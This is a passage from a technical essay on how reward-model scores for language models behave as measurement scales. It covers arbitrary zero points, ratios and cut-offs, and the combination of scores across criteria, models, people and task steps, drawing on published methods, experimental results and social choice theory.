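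That factor describes the worst case and depends on the zero point. In the table, C's total is 30 per cent higher than A's. If we add 1 to every utility, the strategies stay in the same order, but the totals become 5.6 and 5.0, a difference of 12 per cent. The theorem avoids this ambiguity by requiring utilities between 0 and 1, but real judgements of quality have no natural zero.

Zhao and colleagues consider backtracking, in which a model stops to check or revise its reasoning. It may be a strategy like C, because it is often unnecessary on a particular problem but guards against mistakes overall. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning problems, they generated one correct answer with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the judge, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. This shows how pairwise judgements can penalise a useful habit. However,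 both answers in each pair were correct, so the test couldn't reveal the errors that backtracking prevents, and it didn't measure the effect of training a model on such preferences.

As a remedy, they favour collecting a small amount of information about strength, such as by marking especially bad responses. They cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor if the number of such judgements grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Labellers must still use a common unit, but they don't have to assign a number to every pair.

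### Comparing answers to different prompts

Developers could also ask judges to compare responses to different prompts. If judges say whether the medical answer or the poem better fulfils its own request, subtracting 4 from the poem scores is no longer admissible, because it changes the predicted share of judges who prefer the best medical answer to the best poem from 5 per cent to 73 per cent.

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected such judgements on summaries of Reddit posts and on responses to general requests. Two people compared each pair of responses and could call them equal. For summaries, they agreed 69 per cent of the time when both responses answered the same prompt and 62 per cent when the prompts differed. For general requests, the figures were 70.1 and 68.8 per cent. People can therefore compare responses across prompts, though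 somewhat less consistently. Training on these comparisons also raised win rates over ordinary DPO by 5.2 percentage points for summaries and 3.3 points for general requests.

Sun and colleagues give a statistical reason why cross-prompt comparisons might help. A language model's responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators make more errors in comparing them. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the scale of the annotators' noise, about 67.5 per cent of labels are correct. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 77.8 per cent. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, and Sun and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions annotators label these pairs correctly at least as often, on average, as pairs from the same prompt.

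The experiments used existing reward models as simulated annotators. With 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better responses in best-of-n tests than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality. When the two responses were the best and worst of ten, cross-prompt pairs helped less but did no obvious harm.

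The simulated annotators scored every response on a single scale, so the experiments assume that comparisons between prompts have a right answer. Easy comparisons may also provide little information about the responses. In the running example, every poem scores at least 1.5 more than every medical answer, so a simulated annotator would choose the poem at least 82 per cent of the time. Most of these labels would be correct, but the reward model would mainly learn from them that poems score higher. The best-of-n results suggest that enough useful information remains, at least on the datasets tested.

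Even reliable cross-prompt comparisons don't determine whether policy 1 or policy 2 is better. A judge may think a limerick fulfils its request better than a medical answer with a small dosing error does, but still consider correcting the dose far more important than improving the limerick. To compare the policies, the judge has to decide whether replacing B with A matters more on the medical question or on the poem.

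## Ratios, percentages and cut-offs

On the medical question, A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, but this does not mean that A is four times as good. Adding the same constant to both scores changes their ratio without changing any predicted choice.

| Constant added | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.14 |
| −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 16 |
| −1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2 |

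In every row, the scores predict that 82 per cent of judges will prefer A. "Four times as good" is true only in the first row, so it isn't meaningful.

Percentages have the same problem. If training raises the mean score from 2.0 to 2.6, that is a rise of 30 per cent. If we first add 10 to every score, the same 0.6 increase takes the mean from 12.0 to 12.6, a rise of 5 per cent. If we instead subtract 1.9 from every score, it takes the mean from 0.1 to 0.7, a rise of 600 per cent.

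*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) describes a way to steer a language model while it writes. At each step, the method adds a multiple of the reward score to the model's own score for each likely next word, then picks the word with the highest total. The paper reports that this raised the average reward by 19.56 per cent over a baseline that ignores the reward. But the reward model was trained on comparisons between pairs of responses, so its zero point is arbitrary. If the baseline's average was 5.0, the steered model's was 5.98, and subtracting 4 from every score would turn the gain into 98 per cent.

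The steering itself doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every candidate word's score doesn't change which word scores highest. Khanov and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts, and their method's responses won or tied 64.33 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't depend on the reward model's zero point.

A percentage is meaningful if it compares two gains. Suppose one training method raises the mean score by 0.6 and another raises it by 0.9, from the same starting model and on the same prompts. The second gain is 50 per cent larger whatever the scale's unit and zero point. Whitfill and Slocum stated the advantage of cardinal DPO as a percentage of this kind.

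### What odds of 4.5 to 1 mean

Ratios of differences stay the same when the unit or zero point changes, so A's lead over C is always twice its lead over B. Ratios of worth parameters stay the same when the zero point changes, but not when the unit does. A has 4.5 times the worth of B, so judges who compare the two answers should choose A 4.5 times as often as B.

We can't conclude from the choices alone that A is 4.5 times as good as B. That ratio would hold under Luce's choice rule, to which Sun and colleagues trace the use of a Bradley–Terry model in the 2017 work on human preferences. In their simplified version of the rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its utility, so worth would be utility. But the same choices fit equally well if judges choose in proportion to the square of utility, and A would then have only 2.1 times the utility of B.

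The odds also rise when judges are more careful, and they reflect how consistently judges prefer one response, not how strongly they prefer it. If 99% of people choose $101 over $100, the odds are 99 to 1, but $101 isn't worth 99 times as much as $100.

### Cut-offs and the zero point

Suppose a developer releases an answer only if its score exceeds 0. Medical answers A and B pass, and C fails. If we subtract 1 from all three scores, only A passes. All three poems pass, but if we subtract 4 from their scores, only the best passes. Both shifts are admissible, so pairwise data can't justify any of these decisions.

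Some systems generate responses until one's score reaches a threshold. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) calls this rejection sampling, a name Meta used for a different procedure. With a threshold of 3, any of the poems would pass on the first try, but none of the three medical answers would pass.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, shows how far apart zero points can be. Its developers used one reward model to score responses from several preference datasets. Responses that judges had rejected in one dataset averaged 12.08, while those judges had chosen in another averaged −4.23. The developers warn that the scores have no shared zero across datasets.

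Even so, their own training depends on where zero falls, because its length penalty lowers the score of an overlong response only if that score is positive. If we added 10 to every score, the penalty would also lower scores that it now leaves unchanged. Without the penalty, the zero wouldn't matter, because the training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts each group's mean. The trained model won 89.05 per cent of comparisons on a test of hard prompts, up from 83.06. Engineers can tune a rule with an arbitrary zero to work with one reward model, but they would have to tune it again for another.

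A rule can also depend on the zero point less visibly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tests a variant of its training method that compares each score with a running average of past scores, then scales its adjustment by the absolute value of the score. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the comparison, because the average shifts by the same amount, but it does affect the scaling. If 10 is added to every score, the adjustment for a score of 2.0 becomes six times as large. The original method uses the difference between the score and the average, which doesn't change.

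### Centring is not finding a zero

Subtracting the running average is a form of *centring*, which shifts scores by their mean so that they average 0. This is often done only for convenience. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021), which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, sets each model's average reward to 0 so that rewards from different models can be plotted together, though any other shared value would have worked.

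A positive centred score means only that an answer scored above the average of its set, so the score depends on the other answers. Medical answer B has a centred score of 0, but replacing C with an answer that scores 2.0 would lower B's centred score to −1.0. If all three answers recommended a fatal dose, at least one would still have a centred score of 0 or more.

Centring each prompt separately can discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve extra responses to each prompt and subtracted the mean score of these responses from each candidate's score. They kept the top 30 per cent of candidates across all prompts and looked at human ratings of their helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4. With the original scores, the selected responses' mean rating was 3.20 to 3.33 for six reward models, against 2.83 for a random selection. Centring lowered these means by 0.07 to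 0.33.

The candidates were better on some prompts than on others, and centring moved selections away from the prompts with better candidates. So the original zero points carried some information about quality, even in models trained only on pairs. The loss for those models doesn't constrain the zero points, so this may not hold for other networks or datasets.

### Four ways to supply a zero

We can make a score of 0 meaningful by choosing a *reference response* and subtracting its score from every other score on the same prompt. A score of 0 then means that judges are equally likely to prefer the response or the reference, and adding a constant to the new scores would misrepresent this. With medical answer B as the reference, A scores 1.5 and C scores −1.5, whatever constant we had added to the original scores. Some methods for combining reward models use the log-sigmoid of the difference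 from the reference score.

"Better than the reference" means the same thing on every prompt, but how good a response must be depends on the reference. A response can beat a reference that recommends a fatal dose and still be harmful, and a good poem can lose to a Shakespeare sonnet. OpenAI shifted all of InstructGPT's scores by a single amount, so the example answer to a particular prompt could still score well above or below 0, and a score above 0 didn't even show that a response was better than that example.

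We could instead let judges reject every response. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as one more option, with a score of 0. A response's score is then the log-odds that judges choose it rather than reject everything. If the medical scores were on this scale and judges saw one answer at a time, 88 per cent would accept A, 62 per cent would accept B and 27 per cent would accept C.

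We can no longer add a constant to the scores, because that would change these percentages. The ratio of 4 between A's score and B's is therefore now meaningful, but it compares log-odds of acceptance, not quality. A cut-off of 0 is not automatically right, because it would release B, which 38 per cent of judges would reject. A developer who wants 95 per cent of judges to accept a medical answer needs a cut-off of 2.94, and none of the three answers scores that high.

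This zero has the same meaning on every prompt, though judges will probably demand more of a factual answer than of a poem. Rho and Lee account for this difference by giving each prompt its own threshold of acceptability. The method also requires developers to keep the true proportion of rejections in the data. If they discard half of the cases in which judges rejected everything, every score rises by log 2, or about 0.69. A response that only 40 per cent of judges would accept then scores 0.29 instead of −0.41 and passes. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both responses as invalid, but its developers removed those examples.

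Choosing the best of many responses also weakens the cut-off, because the highest score is often an overestimate. In tests on 1,000 film-review prompts, the number of unacceptable responses that scored above 0 and were selected rose from 104 with one sample per prompt to 210 with 32. Raising the cut-off as the number of samples increased, and checking after 16 samples whether a response had already passed, reduced that to 63. However, the judges were simulated. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and the option to reject had the same score on every prompt, so the tests don't show how well the method works when standards differ.

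With a *labelled standard*, judges place each response in a category such as "bad", "normal" or "good". In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the perceived quality of a response follows a normal distribution, and use two thresholds between the categories to find its mean and standard deviation. For example, the thresholds might be set at 0 and 1, with 84 per cent of judges placing a response above the lower one and 50 per cent placing it above the upper one. The mean is then 1, because half the judges place the response above the upper threshold. The standard deviation is also 1, because 84 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean, and that point is the lower threshold.

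If the figures for a second answer are 98 and 84 per cent, its mean is 2, which puts it twice as far above "bad" as the first answer. This is again a ratio of differences, since both distances are measured from the lower threshold.

Such a zero transfers to other prompts only if judges apply the labels consistently, and strict and lenient raters apply them differently. The zero also depends on who supplies the labels. Fang and colleagues took scores from existing reward models and language-model judges, subtracted the training-set mean and placed the thresholds at fixed percentiles. "Good" therefore meant good relative to that dataset, and a worse dataset would have had the same share of good responses. This was enough for their main purpose of estimating how much opinions of each response vary.

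A rubric's writer can set the standard without looking at any responses. In *MetaRubric* (2026), each merit present adds points and each fault present subtracts points, so a response with none of the listed merits or faults scores 0. Suppose giving the correct dose adds three points, giving the warning signs adds one, and making a dangerous recommendation subtracts four. An answer that does all three scores 0, the same as a blank answer. The zero means that merits and faults balance under the weights the rubric's writer chose.

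Numerical ratings also constrain each prompt's zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. When trained with the target, the larger models selected responses rated 0.118 points higher but ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately.

Finally, a developer can choose the cut-off using a *calibration set*, a sample of responses on which the cut-off's effects are known. Passing then means something like "in the top 30 per cent of this sample". Such cut-offs worked fairly well on similar prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose cut-offs that kept 30 per cent of the responses in one half of a dataset, the same cut-offs kept 26 to 35 per cent of the other half. On a different dataset, they kept 46 to 60 per cent for five of the six models.

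A cut-off can also be stricter for some prompts than for others within one dataset. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses from a reference model to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied by prompt. Requiring a response to outscore 90 of those 100 would be equally demanding on every prompt and would use only the order of the scores, but it would again compare responses with one model's output.

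### Whether goodness has a natural zero

All of these zeros depend on what we choose to compare a response with. Someone who believes in a natural zero thinks that some answers are good, some bad and some neither, whatever we compare them with. Recommending a fatal dose, for example, seems bad in itself, not just worse than another answer. The distinction also affects decisions. A developer with three harmful answers should release none of them, but can't learn this from ranking them.

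One way to define such a zero is to adapt a 1966 definition by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, who called a state of affairs indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its absence. An answer's goodness would be 0 if giving it were neither better nor worse than giving no answer. Goodness could then be positive or negative, like electric charge.

The opposing view is that "good" is always short for a comparison. John Broome argued in 1993 that goodness reduces to betterness, so once we know what is better than what, there is no further fact about where zero lies. The example of giving no answer lends this some support. Suppose that without an answer, one user would call a doctor and another would guess the dose. The same mediocre answer leaves the first user worse off and the second better off, so whether its value is positive or negative depends on what the user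 would have done without it.

A defender can reply that the answer still has a definite effect on each user, and that a developer can average these effects over the people likely to ask. A zero based on this average would be relative to a group of users, but evidence about them could show that it was in the wrong place, which no evidence could show about the constant in a Bradley–Terry score. Such a zero is enough for deciding whether to release an answer, even if Broome is right about goodness in general. Calling one answer "four times as good" as another also requires the gaps between scores to measure how much better one answer is than another.

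## Adding the scores of several reward models or several people

Suppose one reward model scores responses for helpfulness and another scores them for safety. Response J scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response K scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. The sums are 4 and 3, so J ranks higher. If we triple every safety score, the sums become 6 and 7, and K ranks higher.

Adding 10 to every safety score would raise both sums by 10 and leave J ahead, so each reward model can have its own zero point on each prompt. The order depends only on the relative size of the two units. If safety has a weight of w, the sums are 3 + w for J and 1 + 2w for K, and K leads whenever w is above 2. Tripling the weight has the same effect as tripling the safety scores, so choosing a weight amounts to choosing a unit, and we can't interpret "equal weights" without knowing what a point on each scale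 stands for.

The plain sum does have a definite meaning, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of both scales. A gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 on either scale, so adding gaps multiplies odds. J's lead of 2 for helpfulness means that 88 per cent of judges find it more helpful, and K's lead of 1 for safety means that 73 per cent find it safer. But the sum weighs how much judges agree about helpfulness against how much they agree about safety. If clearer instructions cut the noise in the safety judgements to a third, the safety gaps would triple and K would win, though nobody had changed their mind about how much safety matters.

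### Standardising each score within a group

A common way to remove the units is to standardise each criterion's scores within a group of responses to one prompt, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Tripling the safety scores then has no effect, but the order of J and K depends on which other responses are in the group. The table gives the sums of the standardised scores after we add another response, either L or M.

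| Third response (helpfulness, safety) | J | K | Third response's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (10, 1.5) | −1.66 | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| M (2, 10) | 0.40 | −1.80 | 1.41 |

L stretches the range of helpfulness scores, which makes one point of safety worth about 9.5 points of helpfulness, so K beats J. M stretches the range of safety scores, which makes one point of safety worth only 0.2 points of helpfulness, so J beats K. Both ratios come from the sample, not from anyone's view of how much safety matters. If the group contains only J and K, they always tie, because standardising makes their gaps on the two criteria equal.

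*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of standardising for training with several rewards. The usual practice is to add the rewards and then apply GRPO to the total. Suppose each of two responses can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one response earns both points and the other earns none, GRPO gives them values of 0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same values if the better response earns only one point. GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them, which gives 1.41 and −1.41 in the first case and 0.71 and −0.71 in the second. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch.

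The extra detail has a drawback when the rewards already have clear units. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and 15 of the 16 are within a length limit. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so after each reward is divided by its standard deviation, keeping to the limit counts about twice as much as being right. If the one overlong answer is correct, it ranks below the short wrong ones. If only 1 answer in 16 were correct and 8 were short, correctness would count about twice as much as length. One could argue for giving rare successes more weight because the model has most to learn from them, but that doesn't show how much a short answer is worth.

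GDPO did well in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. In this test the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could count for up to six times as much in the plain sum. Some of GDPO's advantage may therefore come from changing the weights, which a developer could also have done by hand. In the mathematics tests both rewards were 0 or 1, and GDPO still usually did better. On problems from the AIME competition, a small model answered 29.4 per cent correctly with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO.

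Other papers also use the method, including *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to search for information.

### Good on every criterion

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from what the total should mean. They call a response good on a criterion if a judge would prefer it to a reference response on that criterion. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. They replace each score by the logarithm of that probability,

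u = log σ(r − r_ref),

and add the results. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. If the judgements on different criteria are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on all of them.

In one of their examples, judges prefer the first response to the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two criteria. They prefer the second response 45 per cent of the time on one criterion and 99 per cent on the other. The raw scores add up to about 4.4 for both responses, because the second response's very high score makes up for its low one. The probability of being good on both criteria is 81 per cent for the first response and 45 per cent for the second, so the transformed sum favours the first, which is more balanced.

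Independence matters because the separate scores contain no information about how the judgements overlap. Suppose 80 per cent of judges find an answer helpful and 80 per cent find it safe. The share who find it both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, and assuming independence gives 64 per cent. On the same assumption, an answer that 90 per cent find helpful and 75 per cent find safe gets 67.5 per cent and ranks higher. But if the same judges approve of the first answer on both counts, its true figure is 80 per cent, while the second answer's is at most 75 per cent.

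The references now determine how the criteria trade off, as the weights did before. If the reference scores 0 on both criteria, J has a 70 per cent chance of being good on both and K has 64 per cent. With a safer reference, which scores 1 for safety, J's chance falls to 48 per cent and K's to 53 per cent. The developer still chooses the trade-off, but does so by deciding how safe a response has to be before further safety matters little. Many people will find this easier than deciding how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

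Because the transformation is curved, the reference score has to come from the same prompt. Using a fixed reference score of 0 for every prompt would make the result depend on arbitrary zero points. Wang and colleagues found that the fixed reference did worse than the raw scores.

The sum of transformed scores was tested by training a language model to be both helpful and harmless. At every distance from the starting model, it gave better results than the best weighted sum of raw scores. A response counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria, which is close to what the transformation aims for. A developer who would accept a slightly less safe answer for a large gain in helpfulness might prefer a different test.

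The transformation also reduces the reward for improving answers that are already good. Raising the share of judges who prefer a response to the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the raw score, but less than 0.01 to the transformed one. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, get a similar effect by using an idea from economics, that a hungry person gains more from a loaf of bread than a well-fed one. They multiply any shortfall below a threshold τ by a penalty, and make further gains above it count for less and less. In their search, a threshold of 0 and a penalty of 2 worked best, so a score r becomes 2r below the threshold and log(r + 1) above it.

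They applied this only to the harmlessness score and added the unchanged helpfulness score. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred the new policy to one trained on the plain sum in 75 per cent of harmlessness comparisons and 52 per cent of helpfulness comparisons. But the same threshold applies to every prompt, and pairwise data doesn't fix each prompt's zero point. With the original scores, J gets 3 + log 2, or 3.7, and K gets 1 + log 3, or 2.1. If we subtract 3 from both safety scores, which changes no predicted choice, J and K both get −1. The method can still work with a reward model whose zero points happen to be suitable.

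### Several models of the same thing

Developers also combine reward models meant to measure the same quality, since the models' errors may differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third method gives a lower combined score to responses whose scores vary more across the models.

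Only the mean ranks answers the same way regardless of differences in the models' zero points. The first reward model scored medical answers A and B at 2.0 and 0.5. Suppose a second scores them at 1.0 and 1.4. We then add 10 to the first model's scores, which is admissible. For the variance rule, the table uses a multiplier of 0.5, which worked best in one of the tests by Coste and colleagues.

| Rule | A and B, original scores | A and B, 10 added to the first model |
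|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 and 0.95 | 6.5 and 5.95 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 1.4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.38 and 0.85 | −8.63 and −4.40 |

After the shift, the lowest score always comes from the second model, so the first model's scores no longer affect the result. The variance mostly measures the distance between the two models' zero points rather than their disagreement about the answers.

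We could align the models' scores by subtracting each model's score for a shared reference response, but taking the minimum then favours the reference. With B as the reference, A scores 1.5 higher than B in the first model and 0.4 lower in the second, so A gets −0.4 and B gets 0. With A as the reference, B scores 1.5 lower in the first model and 0.4 higher in the second, so B gets −1.5 and A gets 0. The reference wins unless every model prefers the other answer. This doesn't show which answer is better, but it may suit a developer who wants to depart from a trusted response only when all the models agree.

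In the experiments, the lowest score and the variance penalty both worked well. A much larger reward model supplied the training labels in place of human judges, and in one version the researchers reversed a quarter of these labels. When a policy picked the best of up to 12,500 responses by the mean score of models trained on the noisy labels, its true score eventually fell, but this didn't happen with the lowest score or the variance penalty. The five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, so their zero points probably ended up close together, although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure this.

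*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles generalise better when their members also differ in pretraining. Even these ensembles did not stop policies from exploiting the reward models, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. Members that differ in pretraining are less likely to share a zero point, so it would be worth aligning their zero points before taking the minimum of their scores.

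### Whose unit counts

The scores of J and K could also come from two people. The first values J at 3 and K at 1, and the second values J at 1 and K at 2. The sum favours J, but it favours K if we multiply the second person's scores by 3. Each person's zero point cancels when we compare the two sums, so we don't need to know which person is better off. But we do need to know whether the first person's gain of 2 from J instead of K is larger than the second person's loss of 1.

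By contrast, choosing the response that is best for whoever fares worst requires people's zero points to match, because this rule compares levels of wellbeing between people. J and K tie under this rule, since the lowest value is 1 for both. Adding 1 to the first person's values puts K ahead, and adding 1 to the second person's puts J ahead.

Economists worked out these requirements in the 1970s. Amartya Sen described each kind of comparison between people by the renumberings it allows, as Stevens had done for scales. He showed in 1970 that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies if every person has a separate unit and zero point. A rule that respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two, then has to follow one person's preferences whatever the others want. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that a common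 unit is enough to avoid this result. If people share a unit but have separate zero points, a rule that meets the same two conditions and treats everyone alike has to rank options by the sum of their utilities. Kevin Roberts extended the analysis in 1980 to further kinds of comparison and the rules they permit.

Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices gives each person's scores their own zero point and unit. The noise in a person's choices sets the unit, so adding the scores gives more influence to people who choose carefully or have firm preferences. The sum would be right only if everyone's noise were the same, or if we could correct for the difference.

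### Pooled judgements as an election

Developers rarely fit a separate score for each person. They usually train one reward model on everyone's choices, even though a single score often can't fit the pooled judgements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if judges compare all pairs equally often, such a model ranks responses by Borda count, which here is a response's average chance of being preferred to the other responses.

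This follows from the training loss. When the loss is at its minimum, a response's predicted win probabilities must add up to the same total as its observed win rates, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. The predicted total rises with the score, so the response with the higher observed total also has the higher score.

Borda counts reflect how many people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants and may mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning it raises average value by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80 per cent of users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

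The order can also depend on the other responses that judges see. Suppose 51 per cent of judges prefer one poem to another, so its score is slightly higher. We then add a third poem, a copy of the second with a spelling mistake. Of the judges, 51 per cent prefer the first poem to the copy, while 99 per cent prefer the second poem to the copy. The first poem's average score is still 51 per cent, but the second's rises from 49 to 74 per cent, so the added response has reversed their order, as with L and M. A judge who wants the first poem to win could exploit this by claiming to prefer the misspelt copy to the second poem.

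Pooling does less harm when people disagree at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled scores rank responses by their average value if each person's value for a response differs from the average by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. This condition fails in the college example, because the grant divides users far more than most advice does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons that don't record who made them, even with unlimited comparisons.

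This analysis can also apply to different criteria instead of different people. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, judges compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
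|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious use of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide spread of scores, because judges who applied different criteria disagreed about it. Ranking responses by a score near the bottom of the spread, instead of by the single score, roughly halved the failures. This did not require recording which criterion each judge had used.

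### How much average utility is at stake

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad pooling can be. It assumes that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses one response over another with probability σ(β × (utility of the first − utility of the second)). Here β measures how consistent users are and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility the method's policy reaches, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

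Even unlimited data cannot guarantee finding the response with the highest average utility. In an example with β = 10 and many possible responses, 4.8 per cent of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining users give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. When the special response is offered, nearly everyone in the minority chooses it, while about 52.5 per cent of the majority choose the alternative. As a result, every response wins about half of its comparisons. If each user judges only one pair, no method can tell which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other response.

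In general, the unavoidable factor is close to β/2. It arises because the choice curve flattens out. A utility difference of 1 is a hundred times as large as a difference of 0.01, but it moves the choice probability only 20 times as far from one half. If the curve were a straight line, vote shares would be proportional to average utility differences and the problem would disappear.

RLHF does worse than this minimum of about β/2. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most about β²/4. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with β when judges mostly see comparisons with a popular response that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare ones between two other responses, but the limit leaves the policy to choose between those two.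 *Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the single score with a search for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other policy within the limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion never exceeds the minimum.

All of these results assume that utility can be compared between people. The special response is better on average only if the minority's 1 and the majority's 0.01 are amounts of the same thing and β is the same for everyone. Someone who rejects such comparisons can't say whether RLHF loses average utility. Like the bound Zhao and colleagues proved, these factors describe the worst case and depend on where zero lies, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

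### Values without a common measure

So far we have assumed that the right exchange rate between criteria exists, even if it is hard to find, but some philosophers deny this. Suppose a judge compares a blunt, precise answer with a gentle, slightly vague one and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a comma in the gentle answer would make it the better one, but most judges would say that it doesn't. Joseph Raz called this the mark of incommensurability. A weighted sum can't represent the judge's view, because it gives each answer a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

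The usual reply, that developers have to choose anyway, is a good argument for writing the weights down, but it doesn't show that the weights measure anything. A policy will produce either blunt or gentle answers, and whoever selects K over J acts as if a point of safety were worth more than two points of helpfulness. Stating the weight openly at least lets others criticise it. But choices imply an exchange rate only if they are consistent enough for some weighted sum to fit them, and a developer could choose by tossing a coin.

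We can avoid setting an exchange rate between criteria by giving one of them priority. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues awarded the point for a short answer only if the answer was also correct. A wrong answer then gets 0, a long correct answer gets 1 and a short correct answer gets 1 plus the weight on length, so any positive weight gives the same order. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GDPO, this change raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Reducing the weight on length to a half had changed that share by only about one percentage point or less. Strict priority suits correctness because an answer is either correct or not. If we applied it to graded safety scores, a refusal would rank above any useful answer that carried even the slightest risk.

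Developers can also use a range of exchange rates. Sen suggested this for comparisons between people, because we can often say roughly how one person's gain compares with another's loss. A response that scores 3.5 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety beats J at every positive weight. A developer who thinks a point of safety is worth between 3 and 10 points of helpfulness can choose K over J without picking an exact figure. If the range is 1 to 4, the scores don't determine whether J or K is better.

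## Adding scores over the steps of a task

Of all the quantities in reward modelling, the return has the best claim to be an extensive magnitude. In reinforcement learning, an agent's return is the sum of the rewards over its steps, and stretches of behaviour naturally follow one another. Similarly, if a delivery van drives two blocks and then three more, it has made one drive of five blocks, which costs five dollars if fuel is a dollar per block. Answers are different, because the quality of two answers rarely adds up when they are pasted together.

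Steps of a task can't be joined as freely as rods. We can lay any two rods end to end, but a drive that starts at the bakery can only follow one that ends there. Hölder's axioms also imply that a + b = b + a, but loading the van and then driving to the customer is better than driving there first and then loading it. One reply is that loading an empty van before a delivery and loading it after a failed one are different steps. This reply works if rewards are assigned to actions in particular situations rather than to actions alone.

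### A step worth nothing

Suppose a short route takes three steps with a reward of −1 each and a long route takes six steps with a reward of −0.6 each. The returns are −3 and −3.6, so the short route is better. Adding 1 to every reward changes the returns to 0 and 2.4, which makes the long route better. The order reverses because the shift adds 3 to the short route's return and 6 to the long route's. Doubling every reward would leave the order unchanged. Comparing returns over different numbers of steps therefore requires a ratio scale.

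Zero has a natural meaning here. A step has a reward of 0 if taking it and then stopping is neither better nor worse than stopping just before it.

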